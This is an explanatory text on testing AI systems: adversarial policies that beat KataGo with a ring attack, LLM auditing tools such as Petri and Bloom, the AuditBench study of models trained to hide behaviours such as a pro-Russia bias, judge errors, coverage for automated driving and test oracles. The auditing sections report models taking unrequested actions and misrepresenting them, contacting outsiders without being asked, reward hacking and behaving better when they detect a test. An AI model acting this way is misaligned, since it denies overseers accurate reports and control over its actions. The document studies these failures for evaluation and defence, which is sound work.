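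This was the second weakness the team found. An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which found the ring.

People can use the ring attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players used the attack to beat several other strong programs. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without retraining.

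KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary games rarely lead to the positions that trigger it, so KataGo's wins against strong players were almost no evidence of how well it would play in those positions.

### Retraining against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against one of the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 steps.

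In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested longer training of this kind and two other defences. For one of the other two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The table shows how the defended programs did against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
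| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A stretched ring | 512 | 81% |

The stretched-ring adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

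The remaining defence replaced the type of neural network. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer instead. The original attack also worked on that program, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the vulnerability, because a program that encounters only its own style of play may never explore the positions in which it fails.

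After the nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and new attacks took more computing power when KataGo searched further ahead. But it had not learned a general rule about rings, and had to learn to defend against each version of the attack separately. Human players can defend against all the versions in much the same way. A developer who retests only the failures already found will therefore overestimate how much a repair has achieved.

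### Language models as auditors

For a chatbot, inputs are whole conversations, and testers cannot write enough of them by hand, so developers now use one language model to investigate another. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short *seed instruction*, such as a request to find out whether the model will deceive its employer to avoid being shut down. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores each transcript for deception and other behaviours, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

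Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, a model working as an agent at a fictional company came across evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders when they had suitable tools and explicit freedom to act. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly responding to a familiar story pattern.

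Petri is meant for exploration. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour. Given a description of the behaviour, Bloom uses models to generate many scenarios that might bring it out, play them through and score each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To check the tool, the team instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's scores separated the two for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model turned out to show about as often.

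Neither tool estimates how often a model fails in real use. Importance sampling would require knowing how often each invented conversation occurs among real users and how often the auditor generates it, and nobody knows either figure. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. The scores are more useful for comparing models. On that release's 181 seed instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

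Audit results also depend on the auditor. When Gupta and colleagues measured how far models favour themselves in decisions they should make neutrally, changing the auditor's reasoning effort changed the ranking of several models. In another test, the planted behaviour was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This raised the average score by about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor, and by about six points with the other auditors.

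*ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated auditing to agents that work through a computer's command line and could cause real-world harm.

### Errors by the judge

Gupta and colleagues compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. Serious disagreements came mainly from technical transcripts and borderline behaviour. The result probably makes the Claude judges look better than they are, because the team had refined its instructions partly by correcting those models' mistakes.

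When each judge scored the same transcript five times, GPT-5's scores often varied, while the Claude models' scores almost never did. Averaging several readings would reduce GPT-5's random variation, but it would not correct an error that a Claude judge makes on every reading. Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which helps to the extent that their errors differ.

Some judgements require more knowledge than the judge has. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether a difficult proof is correct or a program works. A judge can recognise flattery by reading the transcript, but it may accept a false report that the tests passed, especially if another model simulated the tests.

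### Finding what triggers a failure

A single failure is more useful once developers know which parts of the situation caused it. To find out, they usually change one condition at a time, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the failure still occurs.

Anthropic did this with the wrongdoing scenarios on seven models. Reporting usually fell the most when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act. With that change, GPT-5's average score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Reporting also fell when the company's leaders were no longer involved in the wrongdoing, and when the wrongdoing was removed. Changing the instructions is therefore a good first step for an operator who wants to prevent unrequested reports.

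Chance can hide such an effect. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour, but varied a lot for those in between. If a model fails on 60% of runs with a certain condition and 30% without it, a tester needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and would usually miss it with only five runs of each.

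Petri's auditor generates a new environment for each run. *Improving Petri Scheming Audits with Environment Blueprints* points out that two runs of nominally the same scenario may therefore differ in their files, users and software, so a change in the result may have nothing to do with the condition the tester changed.

Removing conditions one at a time can also mislead when either of two conditions is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a model lies if its instructions offer a bonus or threaten shutdown, and the failing scenario contains both. The model still lies if a tester removes only the bonus or only the threat, so the tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both would stop the lying and reveal the cause.

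Wang and colleagues compared Go positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The two positions produced similar activity in KataGo's network up to layer 25, then sharply different activity in a few parts of layer 26. Retraining KataGo against the attack had changed its activity in a similar pattern. This gives researchers a specific place to look for the fault, though Tseng and colleagues showed that retraining had not removed it.

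### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues note that falsification generally cannot prove that no failures exist. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to find one if it existed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how often an investigator could find hidden behaviours in language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each version 16 times and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate across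 tools was 22.2%.

These rates show how little a clean audit proves. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and a search with a 35.5% detection rate finds nothing, the probability falls only to 39%. With the best tool, it falls to 30%. (This assumes that the investigator never reports a behaviour that isn't there.)

Repeating the same search may help far less than changing the method, because the investigator has blind spots of its own. One group of models criticised AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the basic investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With a tool that generated varied text for the model to continue, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16.

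Another hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The basic investigator rarely found it. The tool that worked made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These invented users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the trigger. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one of the models and 14 of 16 of another.

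A tool can also distract the investigator. Access to summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. The investigator spent less time on its own questions and often followed Petri's leads, such as signs of self-preservation unrelated to the planted behaviour. Petri's default seed instructions focus on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so they are poorly suited to finding behaviours such as excessive flattery.

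Accidental faults may be harder to find than these, which were planted deliberately through narrow training. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one could do better. The detection rates are therefore only a rough guide to audits of other models. They show that the result depends heavily on the tools and on how the developer trained the model, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no faults unless the same audit has been tested on known faults.

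### Realism

An artificial scenario may produce a failure that would never occur in use, or hide one that would. It can hide failures because many models now recognise tests and may behave better during them. Petri 2.0 added more believable seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic found in the transcripts that some models had missed the temptations, which the more realistic scenarios placed later and among duller material, so the lower scores were probably not a sign of better behaviour.

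Even good audits are easy to distinguish from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied audits for *reward hacking*, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose. By their measure, audit transcripts passed as real only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. The artificial setting therefore does not seem to have caused the failures, at least for this behaviour.

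*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that making user messages more natural did not make whole conversations more convincing, apparently because the harmful scenarios and the structure of the conversations still looked unusual. Dish, an add-on to Petri described by Meridian Labs, instead tests an agent inside the software it uses in deployment, with its real instructions and tools. The auditor then has less to invent, but the situation it creates may still be improbable.

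The importance of an improbable failure depends on who or what chooses the inputs. A rare combination of wind and sensor errors remains rare after engineers discover it, so they can reasonably give it lower priority than a common failure. The ring positions in Go were also rare until people learned they could win by creating them.

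## What it means to have covered the situations that matter

A tester who finds no failures will want to know how much the tests left out. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. If a list contains 50 kinds of road and the tests include 45 of them, coverage is 90%. The figure depends on the list as much as on the tests, since the tester could reach 100% by deleting the five untested kinds from the list.

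Testers of ordinary software often count the lines of code that their tests run, because a test cannot expose a mistake in a line it never runs. This count is of little use for a neural network. What the network has learned is in its weights, and its code performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so processing a single photograph may run all of it. Testers of learned systems therefore measure how well their tests cover other things, such as the situations in which the system has to work, the combinations of features in its data, or the states of the network's artificial neurons. The same tests can score 100% on one of these measures and very little on another.

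### From a kind of event to exact numbers

A test needs exact values, but "a car comes to a closed lane" could describe millions of different events. The standard ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) lists four levels of detail for driving scenarios. A *functional* scenario describes the event in words. An *abstract* scenario puts that description into a form software can process. A *logical* scenario gives each quantity a range, and a *concrete* scenario picks one value from each range.

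For the closed lane, the logical scenario might have the car travelling at 80 to 110 km/h, the first cone coming into view at 50 to 250 metres, and the cones standing 5 to 20 metres apart. With steps of 10 km/h, 50 metres and 5 metres, there are 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 concrete scenarios, and simulating them all covers 100% of that grid. Halving each step gives 7 × 9 × 7 = 441 scenarios, and the same 80 tests cover 18% of them. At the functional level, a single test would give full coverage.

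Someone also has to decide which scenarios belong on the list. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for testing automated driving on limited-access highways, starts from *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Engineers look for these throughout the relevant range of traffic situations and build test scenarios around them. They consider general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leave out the weaknesses of a particular system, including a machine-learning algorithm's failure to classify an object it has detected.

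Because of this omission, different manufacturers and regulators can use the same catalogue of scenarios, but it will not contain a situation that only one company's network misinterprets, such as a truck painted with a picture of an open road. ISO 34502 leaves those situations to a separate analysis that starts from the system. For learned systems, that analysis may be the harder part, since nobody can identify a network's weaknesses by inspecting its weights.

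### Writing down where a car may drive

An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry standards association, gives the example of a system meant for four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing these conditions and divides them into scenery (such as road types, junctions and temporary structures), the environment (such as rain, light and connectivity) and moving things (other road users and the vehicle itself). A developer then states which conditions are included, excluded or allowed only in certain circumstances. For example, a developer might include freeways, exclude snow and allow rain only below 80 km/h.

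Under the standard, developers have to analyse coverage by comparing their test scenarios with the ODD. Coverage is therefore measured as a share of the ODD, which the developer writes. A company that has never tested in snow can raise its coverage by excluding snow from the ODD. This is legitimate if its cars stay out of snow, but snow may begin to fall while a car is on the road.

ISO 34503 therefore separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions the system may encounter where it is deployed. According to the standard, no ODD will in practice list everything in the target domain. A car needs a safe fallback, such as pulling over, for when it leaves its ODD, and testers should include scenarios outside the ODD to check that the fallback works. The fallback is useful only if the car detects that it has left the ODD. If it mistakes deep water for wet asphalt, for example,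 it will keep driving.

### Covering every pair of values

Even a short list of conditions gives too many combinations to test. Four factors with three values each can combine in 3⁴ = 81 ways, and twenty factors with ten values each in 10²⁰ ways. *Combinatorial testing* needs fewer tests because it covers every combination of values within each small group of factors, not across all factors at once. For the four-factor example, the nine tests below include every pair of values from any two factors.

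| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Ahead of the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dry | Day | Freeway | Cones |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | City street | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Country road | Stopped car |
| 4 | Rain | Day | City street | Stopped car |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Country road | Cones |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Freeway | Pedestrian |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Country road | Pedestrian |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Freeway | Stopped car |
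| 9 | Fog | Night | City street | Cones |

All 54 pairs appear in the tests. For example, rain at night is in test 6, and cones on a freeway are in test 1. Nine tests are enough because each covers six pairs. If the car always fails when it meets a pedestrian in fog, it will fail test 7. But if it fails only when it meets cones on a freeway at night, it will pass all nine tests, because none of them combines those three conditions.

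| What the tester counts | Total | Covered by the nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single values | 12 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 54 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 108 | 33% |
| Complete combinations | 81 | 11% |

The number of tests grows slowly as testers add factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values. One tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs would take at least 10,000 tests, because there are 48,450,000 such combinations and each test contains 4,845 of them. Kuhn and colleagues expect about 20,000 tests in practice.

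### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Whether testing all pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many must coincide before a program fails. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions. Kuhn and colleagues counted these conditions for failures in several kinds of software. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports gave enough detail to count them. Testing all pairs would have exposed the fault in 97% of these cases, and the most complicated failure required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none required more than six.

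Testing pairs worked less well on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It detected over 80% of the planning bugs in two classes, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six factors. If six is the limit, covering every combination of six factors is as good as testing everything, at least when each factor has only a few distinct values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that this still doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

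The reports may undercount complicated faults. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls for lack of detail, and a failure that needs many conditions is probably harder to describe. Complicated faults also cause failures less often. If each factor has ten equally common values, a failure that needs two particular values occurs once in 100 uses, but one that needs eight occurs once in 100 million. Failures that rare matter mainly if an attacker chooses the inputs.

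In the 2004 data, failures in products already in use generally required fewer conditions than failures in a large NASA system still under development. This counts against the idea that only complicated faults survive testing. Developers had apparently released products without trying some quite simple combinations of conditions.

### Factors in a learned system

The interaction rule comes from conventional programs. It holds for them perhaps because programmers seldom put more than a few variables into one condition, such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2". A neural network has no such conditions. Each layer combines many numbers from the layer before, so a failure could depend slightly on each of thousands of inputs.

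It is also unclear what the factors are. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes the usual extension to machine learning, which treats the features of the data as the factors. This works for a table of loan applications with columns for income and age, but it works poorly for photographs, because a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and a pair of them means nothing by itself. Testers of a pedestrian detector would instead use properties of the scene as factors, as in the nine tests above.

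Each scene description then matches countless images. Combinatorial testing assumes that a program that handles one member of a class correctly will handle the others. A learned system may detect one pedestrian on a wet night and miss the next because of a coat or a reflection. Suppose it fails on a tenth of scenes with rain at night. Only one of the nine tests contains that pair, so the chance of seeing the failure is 10%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs 29 tests of the pair. These can all use the same scene if the failure is random, but they must use different scenes if the system always fails on a fixed tenth of them. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adds that machine learning has non-deterministic faults, which even exhaustive testing may not reproduce.

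Combinations may be more useful for comparing two sets of data. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* measures the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. If recordings from a new city contain 200 pairs of conditions and 30 of those never occur in the training data, the share is 15%, and the company can test those 30 pairs first. The denominator counts pairs that were observed in the city rather than pairs that someone thought up, although people still choose which conditions to record.

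The evidence that such measures predict errors is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites an earlier analysis in which training data with greater coverage produced a better model. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. Much of this research used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which are very different from traffic scenes. No source here reports how many scene conditions must combine to make a modern driving system or language model fail, so a developer has no good basis for stopping at pairs or at combinations of six.

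### Neuron coverage

Another approach avoids describing situations at all and measures what happens inside the network. An artificial neuron produces a number for each input, and testers count it as active if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. *Neuron coverage* is

(neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons in the network).

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and a program for generating tests. The program takes several similar networks and adjusts an input to make them disagree about it and to activate more neurons. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The resulting inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3%. The accuracy gain is evidence that the inputs were useful, but it may have come from the search for disagreements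 rather than from the coverage. The search also misses errors that all the networks share, which earlier experiments found to be common.

The measure rests on an analogy with code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to find a problem in one of them. A faulty statement is in one place, and running it may reveal the fault, but what a network has learned is usually spread over many neurons, and the same neuron takes part in many kinds of behaviour. Suppose one neuron responds to darkness and another to wheelchairs. Between them, a photograph of a dark street and a photograph of a wheelchair in sunshine activate both neurons, but neither photograph tests the network on a wheelchair in the dark.

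The share of neurons activated also depends on the threshold. If each neuron is active on 5% of random inputs, 100 inputs will activate about 99.4% of the neurons. If the tester raises the threshold so that each neuron is active on only 0.1% of inputs, the same 100 inputs will activate about 9.5%. In both cases, the chance that the inputs include a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips is 0.1%.

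Later measures are finer, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several. One divides the range of values each neuron takes on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts how often tests push neurons outside that range. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that calculates six such measures and apply it to networks including TaxiNet, which uses camera images to help guide a taxiing aircraft. Finer measures are harder to satisfy, but an image of random noise might push many neurons out of range without resembling anything a camera will see.

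In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes a set of tests better. They took existing algorithms that alter images to fool a network and added a reward for activating more varied neurons. Test sets with higher coverage tended to find fewer defects, contain less natural images, and produce wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported a limited correlation between coverage and how well a network withstands altered inputs. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a rival method, states that high coverage does not indicate effective testing.

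Neuron coverage can still show that a set of tests is very narrow. If a thousand tests leave half the network inactive, they probably resemble one another. But a high score is not evidence that the network is safe, and optimising the score may make the tests worse.

### Groups of inputs with high error

Testers can also begin with the errors and look for what they have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed why this is necessary in 2020, using a network that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it 87% of the time. The figure was 94% for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 77% for patients without one. The network had apparently learned to recognise the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed,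 so a tester who covered every label would have missed the problem.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines such a group, called an *error slice*, as a set of inputs whose average error exceeds the overall average by some margin ε and whose members are similar enough for a person to see what they share. Without the second condition, a tester could collect all the errors into one slice with a 100% error rate and learn nothing. The search needs data that the model has not trained on, since a large network gets nearly all its training examples right.

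If somebody has recorded attributes such as the hospital, the scanner and the patient's age, software can search combinations of them for high error rates. *VISLIX* (2025) lists several tools that do this with algorithms for finding frequent combinations. But large searches produce false alarms. Twenty attributes with ten values each give 19,000 pairs of values, and even if the true error rate were the same everywhere, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 950 of them. Engineers therefore have to check a suspicious combination on fresh data.

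*BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that searching recorded attributes works only if the relevant one is in the records, and "chest drain" was not. Newer methods use a second model to group similar inputs. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a model trained on pairs of images and captions to find clusters of similar inputs on which the tested model makes similar errors, then finds the words that best describe each cluster. In 1,235 test cases where the researchers already knew which group of inputs the model handled badly, Domino found only 36% of those groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

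Recent work has tried to make slices more precise. A model that recognises blond hair may do badly on blond men because it saw few of them in training. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that this group can hide separate weaknesses, for example on young men and on men with rosy cheeks, and that a method should keep these apart so developers can repair each one. Each slice it found consisted mostly of images from a single known group in the benchmark. Splitting slices further leaves fewer images in each, so chance has more influence on their error rates.

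For language models, it is often unclear whether a piece of text counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* avoids this problem by comparing two models to find kinds of text on which one does better. This can show a developer what an update has made worse, but it won't reveal a weakness that both models share.

All these methods need examples. If a situation is so rare that the data contain no example of it, no clustering method can find that slice.

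### Checklists for language models

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way of deciding what to test before looking at any data. Their method, CheckList, is a table. The rows are abilities that a language system needs, such as handling negation, names or changes over time. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A simple test with a known answer, such as whether the system recognises "The food was not bad" as no complaint.
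- A change that should make no difference, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "The waiter was rude" to a review.

The second and third kinds don't require anyone to know the right answer to the original input, so a tester can apply them to thousands of real sentences. Templates such as "The [food/room/service] was not [bad/awful]" generate additional test sentences.

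CheckList found many errors in commercial systems that scored well on standard benchmarks, including systems that their developers had already tested extensively. In an experiment, practitioners who used it wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The table probably explains part of this, because testers can see from its empty cells what they have not yet tried.

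The systems of 2020 mostly classified sentences, and current language models handle simple negation easily. Automated auditors such as Petri now do much of the test writing, but people still supply the list of behaviours to look for. A full table means somebody has tested every listed ability, with as many examples as they thought sufficient.

### Known and unknown situations

A car can behave dangerously when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) calls the causes *functional insufficiencies*. They include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, and the standard says such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. A *triggering condition*, such as low sun or an unusual road sign, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard notes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately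 because older safety standards assume the intended behaviour is safe.

ISO 21448 divides driving situations in two ways, by whether they are hazardous and by whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Testers confirm that the car copes | Developers change the car or restrict where it drives |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | Nobody has listed the situation, and the car would fail |

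Developers try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. They can measure progress on the known area as a share of its listed situations, but the unknown area has no such list. Long drives, simulations with random variations and reports from cars in use may reveal some unknown situations, and ISO 34502 includes guidance on random testing within set limits for this purpose. Good–Turing estimation gives a rough idea of how much remains unknown, provided that the trips are a random sample.

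Whether a situation counts as known also depends on how broadly one describes it. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes even though these were a known category, presumably because the engineers did not know which layouts of cones and signs would cause the software to fail. A checklist that marked "construction zones" as covered would not have shown this gap.

The second edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to the project page for ISO's draft, so the 2022 edition still applies. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a newer standard in the 34500 series, which sets criteria for judging scenarios by their frequency, criticality and complexity. These criteria help testers decide which scenarios deserve more attention, whereas a plain coverage figure counts all scenarios equally, however common or dangerous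 they are.

### Who checks the list

Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for this kind of evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted international rules for driverless cars on June 24, 2026. The rules rely on a *safety case*, an argument, supported by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and must keep monitoring the cars after release.

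If the manufacturer writes the scenarios and the assessor picks from them, both will overlook whatever the manufacturer forgot. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) has assessors choose their own confirmatory tests based on the car's features, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, all of which come from the manufacturer. SAE's *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), from an engineering standards body, went further in April, proposing that assessors may name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them. An assessor who has seen several companies' cars is well placed to do this, because an incident with one company's car may reveal a scenario that another company left out.

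Regulators are still discussing the details. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a workshop that first met in October 2026 to discuss how to apply the rules, which are now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Japan has asked the UN group to consider systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, so they will find it harder to work out which scenarios would test its particular weaknesses. In the United States, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and has suggested a chapter on work zones, with comments open until July 2027.

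### A factor missing from the list

Suppose that all nine tests in the earlier table took place on roads without standing water, and that the car always fails in deep water. The tests cover 100% of pairs, and the car passes every test. If a tester then adds water as a fifth factor, with the values none, shallow and deep, the number of pairs to cover rises from 54 to 90. The nine tests cover 66 of these, so coverage falls to 73% although neither the car nor the tests have changed. The 100% figure was correct for the original four factors, but it did not show that the tests left out water.

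A list can also include the right factor but omit the value that matters. Kuhn and colleagues mention the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A horizontal velocity greater than that of the earlier Ariane 4 was alone enough to trigger the software failure. Testing every combination of six factors would have missed the failure if the velocities had all come from Ariane 4 flights.

This objection defeats any claim that full coverage proves safety. It weakens the case for using coverage to find gaps less, because an untested pair is a specific omission that can be corrected. Adding factors to the list also requires few extra tests when the aim is to cover pairs, since the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. A team that is unsure whether water matters can add it by running a few more simulations, provided that the simulator can produce water, but the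 hard part is thinking of water in the first place.

Test results sometimes indicate that a scene description is missing a factor. Suppose a car passes in one rainy night scene and fails in another with the same description, and each result repeats on every rerun. Chance cannot explain the difference, so something outside the description must matter. The tester can then compare the two scenes, or use slice discovery on a larger set, to identify it.

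Operating records can reveal factors that no test included. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends checking the list of scenarios against data from vehicles in operation, to make sure it includes every scenario they have encountered. This works only if the data describe each situation well enough to show that it is new. If a car classifies deep water as wet road and logs only its own classifications, the flood will match a wet-road scenario already on the list.

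## Stating what counts as a failure: specifications, proofs and monitors

A test reveals a failure only if there is a way to tell that the output was wrong. A simulated car can drive through a thousand floods, but the log will contain only speeds and positions until somebody states that entering deep water is a failure. Software engineers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as covering situations in which verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible.

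This problem arises in ordinary software too. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a service that applies medical rules to data and returns one of four results for each rule: pass, fail, warning or not applied. Testers can generate as many random inputs as they like, but nobody knows which result a random input should produce.

*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) cites a survey by Barr and colleagues that distinguishes three kinds of oracle. A *specified* oracle comes from a statement of what the system must do. A *derived* oracle comes from other information, such as the output of an earlier version. An *implicit* oracle detects behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Learned systems seldom crash when they are wrong, so implicit oracles catch few of their errors. Developers mostly pay people to label the right answers,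 which is too expensive for rare failures.

### Agreement as an oracle

Testers who don't know the correct output can run several systems on the same input and investigate when the outputs differ. This is *differential testing*, which DeepXplore uses on neural networks. It misses any error that all the systems share, because their outputs then agree.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found heavy overlap of this kind on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not identify which one.

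Models can also agree on a wrong answer because they read the same misleading evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek to decide how bets on real events had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When the models failed together, it was usually because the documents they had retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, so a fourth model reading the same documents would probably not have helped much.

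*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among independently trained models can pick out right answers better than models trained specifically to score reasoning. In its analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are uncorrelated. An operator can't confirm this without knowing some of the right answers.

### Checking part of the answer

A *partial specification* states a condition that every correct output must meet, without identifying the correct output. A tester may not know the fastest route across a city, but can still check that a planned route is connected, obeys one-way streets and ends at the destination. This check will also accept a legal route that takes twice as long as necessary. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) similarly says of test oracles that a tester needs to know only whether a given test should have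 passed, not everything the system should do. It adds that two engineers may disagree even about that.

*Metamorphic testing* uses partial specifications that compare a system's outputs on related inputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Two of the three kinds of test in CheckList work this way.

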